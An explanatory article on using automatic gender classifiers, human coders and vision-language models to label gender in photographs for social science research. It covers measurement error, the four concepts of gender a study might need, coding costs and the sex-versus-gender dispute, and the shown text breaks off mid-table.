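# Assigning gender from photographs in social science: measurement error, two-category coding and research ethics

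## What gender classifiers do and why social scientists use them

A gender classifier is software that assigns a gender label to a person in an image. Computer scientists also call the technique automatic gender recognition. Most classifiers choose between two labels, woman and man, using only the image. The label is therefore an estimate of how others would perceive the person's gender, which may differ from the person's own gender identity. Social scientists use classifiers to count women and men in collections of photographs too large to label by hand.

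### The research need

Unlike census forms, press photographs and film posters do not record a person's sex or gender, so researchers have traditionally paid people to look at each picture and write down what they see. Joo and Steinert-Threlkeld (2022) explain in *Image as Data* that such studies stayed small because human coders are slow and expensive, and interpret the same image differently. Text is a poor substitute for images. Dietrich, Ko and Shiran (2026) point out in *Double-Edged Sword of Mediated Visibility* that research on how visible congresswomen are in the news has mostly counted who was named or quoted, and that these counts do not show who was on the screen or in what sort of shot.

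Typical questions look like this:

- Do women appear as often as men in the photographs that news outlets post on Facebook, the subject of Pew Research Center's *Men Appear Twice as Often as Women in News Photos on Facebook* (2019)?
- Does the share of women in an image search for an occupation match the share of women who do that job, the comparison behind Pew Research Center's *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches*?
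- Do film posters present women and men differently, and has the difference shrunk over the decades, as Ibrahim, Rahwan and colleagues (2026), in *On-Screen Inertia*, asked of the posters of 11,951 films?
- Do women and men in politics present themselves differently in their own Facebook photographs, one of the two cases that Joo and Steinert-Threlkeld worked through?

Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024) report in *A Longitudinal Analysis of Racial and Gender Bias* that researchers have studied similar questions using advertisements and fashion pictures. They themselves studied about 123,000 images from the New York Times and Fox News between 2012 and 2022. In the sports pages, men made up 89% of the images at Fox and 81.5% at the Times.

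The largest recent example is *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026), which uses 11.3 million pictures collected from Google Images, about 300 for each of some 40,000 English words. Software found 1.2 million faces in them and labelled 67.3% male. At ten seconds per face, a human coder would need about 3,300 hours to label them all, in addition to the time spent finding the faces.

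Researchers can sometimes look up the gender of public figures instead of guessing it from a picture. Dietrich and colleagues used facial recognition, which matches a face to a particular person, on 695,464 segments of CNN and Fox News broadcasts. If a match is a member of Congress, that person's gender is a matter of public record. Researchers can't look up the gender of unidentified bystanders in a news photograph.

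### From photograph to label

The first step is to find the people in each photograph. For its study of news photographs, Pew Research Center ran a face detector, a program that returns the coordinates of a box around each face. It found a face in 22,342 of 44,056 photographs. People whose backs are turned are likely to be left out at this step, before any gender is assigned. Detectors also give each box a confidence score, and Ibrahim and colleagues kept only boxes that scored above 0.9. A higher cut-off excludes more false detections but also misses more real faces. Other systems detect the whole body, which helps when the face is hidden.

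The software then crops each face and resizes it to a standard format, which was 224 by 224 pixels in the same newspaper study. With three colour values per pixel, that makes 150,528 numbers, and a single pixel carries very little information. A neural network condenses these numbers through a long series of simple calculations arranged in layers. Each layer works on the results of the previous one, so early layers detect local features such as edges and later layers combine them into larger patterns. Training determines which features the network uses, whereas in older methods researchers had to specify them by hand. The network that Ibrahim and colleagues used turns each face into a list of 2,048 numbers.

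A last calculation turns the list into a score. In its simplest form it multiplies each number $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds the products and a constant $b$, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{2048}x_{2048} + b)}}$$

Suppose a classifier gives each face a score from 0 to 1, where scores near 1 stand for "woman" and scores near 0 for "man". A score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean that 80% of the people who receive it are women, even though it looks like a probability. The program then applies a threshold, usually 0.5, to label each face "woman" or "man". Faces that scored 0.51 and 0.99 are both recorded as "woman", and the difference between them is lost unless the researcher keeps the scores.

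Since about 2024, some researchers have replaced most of this chain with a vision-language model, an AI model that takes both images and text and can answer questions about a picture. The separate stages are no longer visible, but the output still includes a gender label. Guilbeault and Desikan gave such a model the same instruction for every image and got back a list of objects, the number of faces, and a gender and confidence level for each face. *Beyond Content* (2025), a study of pictures made by text-to-image programs, asked three models directly about gender, allowed the answers "male", "female" and "neither", and accepted a label only when at least two models agreed.

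### Who made the training labels

Developers set the weights by training the network on thousands of labelled faces. They compare its scores with the labels and gradually adjust the weights to bring the two closer. Any assumptions the labellers made about what women and men look like therefore pass into the classifier.

Pew Research Center trained its classifier on 14,351 images of men and 12,630 of women. Some came from existing research collections and some from a website of Brazilian election results. The team also compiled lists of black, Asian and older celebrities, and for each of the 100 most populous countries it downloaded the results of searches such as "French man", using the search phrase as the label. A researcher then checked every face and removed errors, such as men who appeared in pictures of women. Many of the labels therefore record what a website or a researcher took the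 person's gender to be.

About 27,000 faces is a small training set for a large network, so Pew started with a network that other researchers had trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object in 1.2 million pictures. The team added new layers on top and trained those first, then adjusted the upper layers of the original network. This method, called transfer learning, makes it feasible for a small research group to build a custom classifier.

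Many social scientists use ready-made libraries or commercial services instead of building their own classifiers. *Refusal as Silence* (2024) puts these tools first in its list of methods and cites a study that ran the DeepFace library on pictures accompanying news about AI and found women under-represented. Anyone who uses such a tool also adopts its labels, often with no way to check them. For *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (2020), Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues read the documentation of 92 image databases used for facial analysis and repeatedly found the same two gender categories, male and female. The vast majority of the databases cited no source for their race and gender categories and did not document how annotators had applied them.

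A classifier does best on pictures that resemble its training pictures, and a social scientist's collection may not resemble them. For Pew Research Center's *The challenges of using machine learning to identify gender in images* (2019), researchers trained 2,400 models of the same design, each on 1,204 faces, half of them women, and varied only where the faces came from. Models trained on a mixture of seven collections labelled 87% of the test faces correctly, while those trained on a single collection labelled between 74% and 82% correctly. The mixed models had an advantage because the test faces came from the same seven collections. These models were deliberately small, and the percentages are out of date. By 2024 the gender labels of Ibrahim and colleagues matched the majority verdict of five human coders on 98% of a sample of news images.

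### Which cues settle the label

Training a classifier produces a set of weights but no list of reasons for its labels. One way to look for those reasons is to cover parts of an image and see whether the label changes. For Pew Research Center's interactive web page *How Does a Computer "See" Gender?*, researchers took photographs of the Center's staff, covered one region of each face at a time, moving along a grid, and ran the classifier on every altered picture. They used their most accurate model trained on mixed faces, which Pew found to be right 90% of the time. The page's designers, Baronavski and Bell (2020), turned the exercise into a game in which the player sees a face under a 10-by-10 grid and must find which of five squares changes the label when covered.

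The square that flipped the label sometimes lay in the middle of the face and sometimes covered an ear or a piece of forehead that a person would think irrelevant. A region that flipped the label for one face did nothing for the next, and no consistent pattern emerged. A small disturbance can flip the label of a face with a score of 0.52, while a face at 0.99 needs a large one, so a flip caused by covering an ear may only mean that the score was close to the cutoff. Pew calls the tool relatively simple and allows that more advanced systems might behave differently. Still, the exercise gives no support for assuming that a classifier relies on beards and hairstyles, as a human coder might.

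In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) removed almost everything from photographs to test how well a model could still predict their gender labels. They used two public collections, COCO and OpenImages, whose "male" and "female" labels are based on annotators' impressions. For each way of altering the pictures, they trained a new model and tested it on pictures altered in the same way. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher "female" score to a randomly chosen picture labelled female than to a randomly chosen picture labelled male. Random guessing would give 50%.

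| What the model received (COCO pictures) | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole picture | 93.4% |
| Person only, background blacked out | 92.7% |
| Background only, person's exact outline masked | 79.6% |
| List of the objects present, no image | 75.4% |
| White silhouette of the person on black | 74.8% |
| Background only, rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| Positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8% |
| The same points, centred and scaled to one size (pose alone) | 58.0% |
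| White rectangle showing the person's size and place | 58.0% |
| Average red, green and blue of the picture | 58.0% |

A classifier can predict a person's gender label better than chance from three numbers giving the photograph's average colour. This is probably because many pictures of men in the collection show grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear close up. People labelled female filled 18% of the frame on average, and people labelled male 13%. Skateboards and ties were associated with the label "male", and handbags and hair driers with "female".

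Meister and colleagues conclude that what such a model predicts is close to an "incoherent concept", perhaps only the appearance of the people most likely to be holding an umbrella. The results at the top of the table do not support the strongest version of that claim. Blacking out the entire background lowered the model's score by less than one percentage point, so when a person is in plain view, their appearance supplies nearly all the information the model needs. The surroundings probably matter most when the figure is small, blurred or turned away.

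That is still enough to bias a study. Suppose a researcher compares how often women appear in kitchens and on sports fields. A classifier that relies on the scene will label ambiguous figures as women in the kitchen and as men on the field, creating part of the difference the researcher is trying to measure. Statisticians call this differential error, meaning that the rate of labelling error depends on the outcome being studied. Cropping to the face, as Pew did, removes most of the background, but a vision-language model given the whole picture still receives it. Guilbeault and Desikan left the search term out of their prompt, so the term could not affect the label, but the background still could.

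### Counting right and wrong labels

To measure a classifier's errors a researcher needs reference labels, meaning labels to treat as correct, whether they come from self-report, records or human coders. A confusion matrix sets the two kinds of label against each other. This one describes 100 invented people:

| | Classifier says woman | Classifier says man | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference label woman | 30 | 10 | 40 |
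| Reference label man | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

Recall, calculated along a row, is the share of people in a category whom the classifier puts there. It is 75% for women (30 of 40) and 90% for men (54 of 60). Precision, calculated down a column, is the share of people the classifier puts in a category who belong there. It is 83% for women (30 of 36) and 84% for men (54 of 64). Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is 84%, which does not show the gap between the two recall figures. Pew Research Center describes a model with a larger gap, which has an accuracy of 76% but recognises 93% of the men and only 60% of the women.

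The classifier in the table counts 36 women where there are 40, because it labels ten women as men and only six men as women. If it had labelled ten men as women, the total would have been exactly right, with twenty people mislabelled. Precision also depends on the proportion of women and men in the photographs. If both recall figures stay the same but there are 20 women and 80 men, the classifier correctly labels 15 of the women but also labels 8 men as women, and its precision for women falls to 65%. Precision on one collection of photographs is therefore a poor guide to precision on another.

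The reference labels used to measure a classifier's accuracy also have weaknesses. Pew Research Center had three online workers code the gender of each of 998 faces, then calculated an accuracy of 87% from the 920 on which all three agreed. The 78 faces it left out were presumably the hard ones, so the figure probably overstates the classifier's accuracy.

### Errors, categories and consent

Wrong labels cause misclassification bias, an error in an estimate that adding more pictures does not remove. The 67.3% male share that Guilbeault and Desikan report has a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points, but this covers only sampling error. If their model misclassified 5% of women as men and 5% of men as women, the true share would be about 69%, far outside that margin.

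A classifier with two labels classifies a non-binary person, someone whose gender identity is not exclusively woman or man, as one or the other, and the stored data don't show the mistake. Better accuracy would not fix this, and adding a third label is not enough by itself. *Beyond Content* also used its "neither" label for pictures on which the models disagreed, and left all pictures labelled "neither" out of the percentages of women and men.

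Most of the people in the photographs never agreed to let anyone label them. A face that someone posted online for friends can end up in a training set or in a study's data, and no research team could ask 1.2 million people for permission. One defence of the practice is that a study that publishes only totals exposes no individual, and that without such totals it is hard to show that women are missing from the news. Researchers who know the technique well disagree about using it. Pew Research Center used a classifier because its staff could not have sorted thousands of images by hand, and it also published the tool's limits. Meister and colleagues, who had to train gender classifiers to make their argument, write that they do not condone automated gender recognition in practice.

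## Deciding which kind of gender the study needs

The same label can be correct in one study and wrong in another. Suppose a woman on a building site wears a helmet, a loose jacket and heavy boots, and most people who see her photograph take her for a man. If a classifier labels her "man", the label is wrong for her sex and gender identity but correct for her perceived gender. A researcher therefore has to decide which of these the study is about before measuring the classifier's accuracy.

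Construct validity is the fit between a measurement and the concept it stands for. High agreement with human coders does not establish it. The 98% match that Ibrahim and colleagues found is good evidence about perceived gender but weak evidence about identity, because the coders saw only the pictures.

The choice of concept also changes the numbers. In *Formatting the two-step gender measure*, Holtzman and Saperstein (2026) asked 1,491 US adults about their sex at birth and then their current gender. They found that 51.6% gave their sex as female and 50.2% gave their gender as woman. In a separate sample of 2,402 people who had previously identified as lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender, the figures were 60.4% and 54.2%. A gap of 1.4 points matters to a study that reports shares to a tenth of a point, though it would not overturn a finding that men appear twice as often as women in news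 photographs.

### What a photograph shows

| Concept | Evidence in a photograph | What makes a label correct | A question that needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Indirect signs, such as a beard or body shape | A birth record, or the person's answer about their sex at birth | Do female and male patients recover equally well? |
| Gender identity | No direct evidence, though appearance is often a good clue | The person's own statement | How many women, men and non-binary people work in astronomy? |
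| Gender presentation | The clothes, hair and make-up themselves | Correct use of a written list of cues | Has the way film posters dress women changed? |
| Perceived gender | The visual cues that viewers use | The judgement of the viewers the study is about | Do newspaper readers see as many women as men? |

Sex usually refers to differences in genitals, chromosomes or hormone levels, which an ordinary photograph does not show. Hormone treatment can alter the outward signs of sex, and young children have few of them. Holtzman and Saperstein add that even a truthful answer about sex at birth is only a distant proxy for the biological characteristics researchers may care about, some of which change during life.

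The UK's Office for National Statistics defines gender identity as a person's sense of their own gender, according to the Government Statistical Service's *Developing sex and gender identity harmonised standards* (2026). Only the person can report it, and their answer depends partly on the wording of the question. The General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, offered "woman" and "man" as answers in 2018 but "female" and "male" in 2020. Holtzman and Saperstein report that more than a third of the panel members whose answer changed moved from "woman" or "man" to "none of these". Some may have come to see themselves differently, but others may have rejected "female" and "male" as terms for sex. A researcher who collects self-reports to check a classifier should therefore keep the exact question with the data.

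Gender presentation is the only one of the four that a photograph shows directly. But the person in the picture may not have chosen it. For example, a film studio picks the costume an actor wears on a poster, and an employer picks the uniform a worker wears.

Perceived gender has no true value apart from what viewers see, so if seven out of ten viewers see a woman, that proportion is the measurement. Pew Research Center left faces out of its accuracy test because coders disagreed about them, but those faces would belong in a study of perceived gender, since the disagreement is part of how people see them.

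A cartoon or AI-generated figure that depicts no real person has no sex or gender identity. Its creator may say that it is a girl, but someone who sees only the picture has to judge by its appearance. A study of such figures can therefore measure only perceived gender or presentation, and its reference labels still have to come from people. *Beyond Content* used agreement between models as its test, but models may agree because they share a bias, so their agreement can't show what human viewers would see.

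### Matching the concept to the question

Researchers who study race have faced the same problem, since a person's racial identity can differ from the race others ascribe to them. *Using gender in surveys* quotes their conclusion that which dimension of race matters probably depends on the outcome being studied. A recruiter who rejects an applicant after a glance at the photograph is acting on perceived gender, whatever the applicant's identity. A study of how newspapers portray women also concerns the gender that readers perceive.

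The choice is different for a study that counts who holds a job. Rasmussen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Gender Inclusive Methods in Studies of STEM Practitioners*, collected the methods of 119 earlier studies of gender equity in science and engineering. Many had inferred gender from first names, often with an algorithm, and some had used photographs or looked at people in person. Rasmussen and colleagues recommend that researchers let people report their own gender and never assign it automatically.

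Asking people their gender works well for a count of the workforce, but it leaves out those who don't reply, and the result is biased if women reply more often than men. Employers' records cover more people but may contain sex, gender identity or a clerk's assumption. Self-report would be unsuitable for a study of media portrayal, which needs to measure the gender that readers perceive. For example, a woman photographed on a building site could truthfully say that she is a woman even if newspaper readers had taken her for a man.

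Some studies need two concepts of gender. In Pew Research Center's comparison of image searches with real occupations, the share of women in the pictures is based on perceived gender, while official employment figures generally come from what people reported in surveys. This difference in definitions matters little if the gap between the two shares is large, but it could produce a gap of one or two points by itself.

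Joo and Steinert-Threlkeld ask whether women and men in politics present themselves differently on Facebook. This question also has two parts: each politician's gender, which the researcher can take from public records, and their presentation, which the researcher can take from the photographs. If a classifier inferred gender from the photographs too, the study would be partly circular. A classifier that had learned to associate long hair and make-up with women would tend to label politicians with long hair and make-up as women, and the study would then find that women wear more make-up.

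### The perception argument and Stack Overflow

Many researchers defend two-category labels by saying that they are measuring perceived gender. Amendola, Rulli and colleagues (2026) make this argument unusually clearly in *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering*, though they use names instead of photographs. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, doesn't display users' gender, so the researchers used a program called genderComputer to label each user male, female or unknown based on their username and country.

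They write that they aimed to approximate the gender a typical user would infer from the same information. They expect this perception to be binary and to rest on cultural assumptions, so they consider two labels a reasonable proxy for studying bias. When they checked the program against human judgements, its precision was about 90% for men and 80% for women.

The same reasoning applies to photographs. If readers sort strangers into women and men, a study of how readers react should use the readers' categories, even when they misclassify someone. But the researcher's label has to match what those readers perceive, and their perception has to affect the outcome.

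On Stack Overflow the first condition is doubtful. The program relies on how often women and men have a given name in the user's own country, which can make it better at guessing the user's gender but worse at guessing what gender readers perceive. For example, Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's in the United States. The program would probably label an Italian Andrea male, and would probably be right, but an American reader might picture a woman.

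The program also leaves many people out. It assigned a gender to 622,995 of the roughly one million people who had answered questions and given a name and a location. A username that the program cannot classify may suggest no gender to a human reader either, so "no impression" is a third possible perception, which the study excludes.

The researcher has to ask what the audience of a photograph could see. A newspaper reader sees the whole picture and often a caption with a name and a pronoun, while many classifiers receive only a small crop of the face. Coders who stand in for readers should therefore see the page as it was printed. If readers take a blurred figure on a football pitch for a man, "man" is the correct perceived gender, even if the figure is a woman. A classifier's use of the background is therefore a flaw only when it relies on the background more than readers do.

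The visual cues people use to judge gender also vary by culture and period. In the nineteenth century many European and American families dressed small boys in skirts, so a coder today may see a girl in a portrait that the family's neighbours would have recognised as a boy. A study of how people saw such pictures at the time therefore needs captions, letters or other records from the period.

Even within the Stack Overflow study, only some outcomes could depend on perceived gender. One is which answer the person who asked the question marked as best, because that person can see the usernames. Amendola and colleagues compared how often people accepted a man's answer when a language model preferred a woman's with how often they did the reverse. They found no systematic pattern, and the rates differed by less than two percentage points.

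Another outcome was reputation, the score users earn from votes and accepted answers. Earlier studies had found that men's average score was about twice women's. Amendola and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to men writing more answers, since the scoring system rewards volume. How much someone writes depends on their own time, confidence and experience, and perhaps on how others have treated them, so the label here is mostly a proxy for the user's own gender.

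The difference matters for women who choose male-sounding usernames to avoid bias, a practice the researchers acknowledge. Labeling these users "male" is correct in a study of how others judge their answers, but not in a study of how many answers women write.

The kind of gender a study needs from portraits on company websites also depends on its question. Researchers could use gender perceived from the portraits to study which profiles strangers click on, because strangers have little else to go on. Perceived gender is a poor basis for estimating the company's pay gap, because the employer who sets pay knows the staff personally and has their records.

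### Measuring femininity and masculinity on scales

A two-category label also hides differences among women and among men. To measure these, Magliozzi, Saperstein and Westbrook (2016), in *Scaling Up*, proposed that surveys add separate scales for femininity and masculinity. Pao and Uchikoshi (2026), in *An Adaptation of Gradational Gender Scales in a Japanese Sample*, give the two questions as "In general, how do you see yourself?" and "In general, how do most people see you?" Respondents answer each question on both scales, which run from 0 ("not at all") to 6 ("very").

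Fewer than a quarter of the respondents in *Scaling Up* described themselves as very feminine and not at all masculine, or as very masculine and not at all feminine. The university announcement of the research, *More gender diversity needed in survey questions* (2016), reports that 7% of 1,500 US adults surveyed in November 2014 gave the same rating on both scales. Another 4% were men who saw themselves as more feminine than masculine, or women who saw themselves as more masculine than feminine. Much of this variation is among people who are not transgender, so adding a transgender category to the usual question would not reveal it.

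The question about other people comes closest to measuring perceived gender, but it records what respondents believe others see. A researcher could test that belief by having strangers rate photographs of the respondents on the same scales. Coders could also use these scales to rate the pictures in an existing collection, which would let them record that a woman looks both feminine and masculine.

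A classifier's score can't replace such a rating. A score of 0.6 for "woman" may mean that the face is blurred or unlike the training pictures, not that the person looks slightly feminine. The score also runs on a single scale from man to woman, so it can't rise for one without falling for the other. Magliozzi, Saperstein and Westbrook used two scales to avoid assuming that one must fall as the other rises.

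The scales do not transfer easily between cultures. Pao and Uchikoshi gave them to Japanese adults, mostly in their twenties and thirties, in October 2023. About 22% of men skipped the femininity question, and about 22% of women skipped the masculinity question. On the scale that matched the respondent's gender, the most common answer was 3, the midpoint, whereas the median among people of similar age in the United States and Europe was generally 5 or 6.

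This doesn't prove that Japanese women see themselves as less feminine than American women do. The US survey prompted people who had left an answer blank, and the Japanese one did not. Earlier research had also found that Japanese respondents choose midpoints more often, and the translation changed the questions slightly. Coders in Tokyo and Chicago may likewise mean different things when they rate a photograph 3, so a study that compares countries should have some pictures rated by coders in both.

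### The dispute over sex and gender

Sociologists object when software treats gender as a physical fact, both because gender is an identity, which others can't observe, and because it is something people do in interaction. Pennisi, in *Operationalization of (Trans)gender in Facial Recognition Systems* (2024), quotes the sociologists West and Zimmerman, who in 1987 described gender as the activity of managing one's conduct in light of what others consider appropriate for one's sex category. Pennisi also reports Os Keyes's 2018 review of research papers on gender classifiers, which found that 94.8% of them treated gender as binary, 72.4% as unchangeable and 60.3% as physiological.

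If gender is identity, a label assigned from a photograph is at best a guess, and the researcher should ask the person. If gender is also interaction, how others read someone's appearance is part of the subject, and a photograph is reasonable evidence of one such reading. Neither view supports calling the label the person's gender without qualification.

Other researchers want sex recorded in its own right. Alice Sullivan, a professor at University College London, reviewed the question for the UK government. Sullivan (2025), in *Review of data, statistics and research on sex and gender*, argues that sex affects health, crime, education and pay, and that analysts can't separate its effects from those of gender identity if one question mixes the two. She recommends that surveys ask about sex at birth by default, ask about transgender identity separately, and avoid the word "gender", which can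 mean sex, social roles or identity.

Her counts of questionnaires in the UK Data Service archive show how far the meaning has shifted. Of the 50 from the 1980s, 49 asked about sex under that name. Of the 70 from 2020 onwards, only 12 did, and 47 asked about gender identity, often under the label "gender". Anyone who compares the share of women in photographs with survey figures over several decades should check whether the survey question changed.

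Sullivan also says that researchers may lawfully record sex by observation, provided they state this in the record. Her examples are face-to-face interviews, where asking can seem rude. The same rule, applied to photographs, would allow a column headed "sex, observed from photograph", although a photograph gives a coder less information than a meeting does.

Critics reject classifying people by observation even when it is done in person. The geographers Jay Todd and Felicity Callard published the first peer-reviewed reply to the Sullivan Review. In the University of Glasgow's *UK research and trans inclusion threatened by Sullivan Review recommendations* (2026), Callard warns that observation could miscategorise people whether or not they are transgender. Todd and Callard also argue that the review's binary model of sex misrepresents the science and would exclude transgender people from research.

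The 2023 round of the European Social Survey provides some evidence on how often observation fails. Respondents chose "a man", "a woman" or "other" for themselves, and interviewers separately coded each of them as male or female without a set question. Trans Safety Network (2026), a campaign group, compared the answers and found that interviewers in Austria had coded 6.5% of the people who called themselves women as male, and 1.3% of those who called themselves men as female. It found no such mismatches in Germany or Iceland.

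The group concludes that observation is unreliable. The Austrian rate of miscoded women is too high for transgender respondents to explain most of it. But interviewers are also unlikely to have misread one woman in fifteen during a long conversation. Some probably pressed the wrong key, which the group does not rule out. Observed sex can therefore contain substantial errors, but the figures do not show how many are errors of perception.

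Stanford University's *Stanford sociologist urges rethinking of sex and gender in surveys* lists the reforms that Saperstein and Westbrook want, the first of which is that surveys consistently distinguish sex from gender. Sullivan wants the same distinction, but the two sides disagree about which to collect by default and how to ask. Sullivan rejects the phrase "sex assigned at birth". Holtzman and Saperstein use it, but they consider the question intrusive in some settings, such as workplaces that can't guarantee confidentiality.

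Governments have moved towards recording sex at birth. A US executive order of January 2025 requires the federal government to recognise only two unchangeable sexes. In April 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled that "sex" in the Equality Act means sex at birth (House of Commons Library, *Supreme Court judgment on the meaning of "sex" in the Equality Act*, 2026). In a workplan updated in October 2026, the Government Statistical Service (2024) announced a standard with two targets, sex at birth and sex as modified by a Gender Recognition Certificate. Its standard for gender identity is still in development.

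A photograph can't distinguish between those two targets, because a certificate does not change anyone's appearance. The legal definition also can't settle what a study of newspaper readers should measure. If readers see a transgender woman as a woman, "woman" is correct as her perceived gender, but "female" is incorrect as her sex at birth. To find out how often such labels are wrong, researchers need records or answers from some of the people pictured if they are studying sex at birth, or judgements from people who look at the pictures if they are studying perceived gender.

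## Choosing human coders, a classifier or a vision-language model

After deciding which kind of gender to measure, researchers must choose who or what will label the pictures. Human coders are the obvious choice for perceived gender, because such studies are about the impressions people form, but labeling more pictures takes them more time. Software can label a million faces almost as easily as a thousand, but it repeats the same mistakes across all of them.

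| Option | Cost | Control | Repeatability | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained coders | Highest per face | The team writes the rules and can discuss hard cases | Another team may judge hard cases differently | Coders share the same assumptions |
| Crowd coders | A few cents per label | Written instructions only | A new crowd gives slightly different labels | Careless answers |
| Classifier the team trains | Training labels and staff time, then very little per face | Full | Exact, if the team keeps the model | Errors on pictures unlike the training faces |
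| Open-source package | Very little | The team can inspect and modify it | Exact, if the team keeps the same version | Categories or training faces that don't suit the study |
| Commercial service | A fee per picture | Almost none | The company can change or withdraw it | Errors the researcher can't trace |
| Vision-language model | A fee per picture, or the team's own computers | The wording of the question and the answers allowed | Exact only for a saved copy with fixed settings | Refusals and sensitivity to wording |
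| Image with name or profile text | Depends on the tools | Depends on the tools | Profiles and search results change | Labels that reflect more than the picture shows |

### Human coders

*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) used human coders on an unusually large scale. The researchers collected the top 100 Google images for each of 3,495 social categories, such as "nurse" and "neighbour", and used software to extract the faces. They hired 6,392 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anonymous workers do small paid tasks. Three coders labelled each face "female", "male" or "non-binary", and the majority decided. To catch careless workers, the researchers asked each coder for the opposite of "down". They discarded the labels of the 15% who failed and hired replacements.

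Coders chose "non-binary" in 2% of their judgements. The researchers set those answers aside and collected new ones until every face had three labels of "female" or "male", so the main results contain only two categories.

All three coders agreed on 91% of the images. Guilbeault and colleagues also report Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. It is 0 if coders agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 if they always agree. Their value is 0.48, which is hard to reconcile with the 91%. If three coders agree on 91% of faces and split two to one on the rest, a randomly chosen pair of coders agrees 94% of the time. With two categories, Gwet's formula puts chance agreement at 50% or less, so the result should be at least

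$$\frac{0.94 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.88$$

The researchers may have calculated the agreement figure of 0.48 from a different set of labels, such as one that still included the "non-binary" answers. Researchers should report which labels their agreement figure covers.

High agreement suggests that similar coders would assign the same labels again, but it doesn't show that the labels match people's gender identities. Guilbeault and colleagues say they measured the gender that internet users perceive, but all their coders lived in the United States, so the labels reflect American perceptions. They repeated the analysis on 511,946 images of 72,214 celebrities whose self-identified gender was on record, and the findings held. This supports their conclusions about online images, but it doesn't show how often the coders misjudged strangers.

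Trained coders can agree closely on gender. In *Crowdsourcing Image Extraction and Annotation*, Jofre, Berardi and colleagues (2020) had three coders label the same 185 faces from one issue of Time magazine. Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance agreement, was 0.93 for gender, compared with 0.72 for race and 0.36 for image quality. In earlier trials, most of the faces that student coders marked "unknown" belonged to babies or young children, so the team added a separate label for whether the person was an adult.

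The team then moved the work to Mechanical Turk. Each job contained 25 or 50 faces, including three hidden test faces that the student coders had all labelled the same way. Two workers labelled each face. If they disagreed, the team kept the label of the worker who had agreed more often with other workers and made fewer mistakes on the test faces. Jofre and colleagues report results comparable to those of methods that use five labels per image.

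They paid $2.25 per job, aiming for $8 to $10 an hour. That came to between 4.5 and 9 cents per face, for which workers labelled gender and several other features. *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems* paid $15 an hour. At that rate, and at ten seconds per face, three gender labels cost 12.5 cents before the website's fee. Labelling 2,000 faces would cost $250, while labelling the 1.2 million faces that Guilbeault and Desikan studied would cost $150,000. Researchers with a few thousand faces therefore have little reason to use software.

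### Classifiers

Replacing human coders with software can change a study's results. When Guilbeault and colleagues used a deep learning classifier on their Google images, women appeared even more underrepresented than in the human coders' labels.

A team that trains its own classifier can choose the categories and training faces but can't control which errors the classifier makes. In the 2019 experiment described in Pew Research Center's *Methodology*, mixed training faces produced the most accurate models. Pew trained 300 models on each of eight training sets, one from each of seven collections and one drawn from all seven.

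Every model was trained on equal numbers of women and men, but the models from each of the eight training sets still recognised one gender better than the other. Models from six sets did better on men, and models from the other two did substantially better on women. Pew Research Center found no clear way to predict from the training faces which gender a model would recognise better. A balanced training set therefore does not rule out a gap as wide as the one Pew warned about, with 93% recall for men and 60% for women.

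Chance also affected accuracy. The best of the 300 models trained on mixed faces scored 90%, three points above the average, although all had the same design and used faces from the same seven collections. A team that trains only one model can't tell whether its score is due to luck. Today's classifiers are far more accurate, but it still makes sense to train several and compare their errors for women and men.

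A team that uses an open-source package does not have to train its own model. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) compares three popular tools, FairFace, CLIP and DeepFace, on 1,832 AI-generated faces whose intended gender the researchers knew. FairFace and CLIP were right more than 99% of the time, and DeepFace was right 93% of the time. Generated faces are probably easier to classify than most photographs because they tend to be clear and conventional.

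An older test of DeepFace gave a very different result. Luo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *A Sociotechnical Lens for Evaluating Computer Vision Models*, an early version of *Refusal as Silence*, ran it on 87 thumbnails of YouTube and TikTok videos. Its recall was 44% for women and 42% for men. Both figures are below the 50% expected from random guessing, and swapping every label would have raised them above it. The most likely explanation is a mistake in matching labels to faces, although difficult pictures may have contributed. GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI, had a recall of 96% for women and 97% for men on the same thumbnails. Researchers should test a package on their own pictures and investigate any result that looks implausible.

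OpenAI trained CLIP to match images with captions rather than to classify gender, so a researcher can supply two phrases, such as "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man", and record which fits each picture better. *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation* (2026) tested ten wordings on several versions of CLIP. No wording was consistently best, but averaging them gave more stable results, with an accuracy of 92% to 96% on whole faces.

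When the pictures showed only the area around the eyes, accuracy fell to between 65% and 76%, and nearly all the additional errors were women labelled as men. With most prompt wordings, CLIP labelled over 95% of the men correctly but often fewer than 60% of the women. A study of photographs from the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people wore masks, could therefore undercount women.

Commercial services such as Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition and Face++ require the least technical skill, but customers can't retrain them or examine the faces they were trained on. Audits have found that some services make far more errors on some groups than on others, and some companies have stopped offering gender labels. A commercial service is still the right choice if the researcher wants to study the service itself. *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems* focuses its main analysis on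 Google Cloud Vision because many businesses use it and it shares technology with Google's image search.

### Adding names and profile text

Some photographs come with a name or short biography, which can help when the picture is unclear. In *Inferring Gender from Names on the Web*, Karimi, Wagner and colleagues (2016) tested a name-based method on 1,416 academics whose gender researchers had established from CVs, pictures and institutional websites. They searched Google for each person's full name and ran the first five thumbnails through Face++. The pictures did not have to show the right person, because the method assumed that people who share a full name usually share a gender, even when the first name alone is ambiguous.

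| Method | Recall, women | Recall, men | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genderize (first names) | 86% | 77% | 82% |
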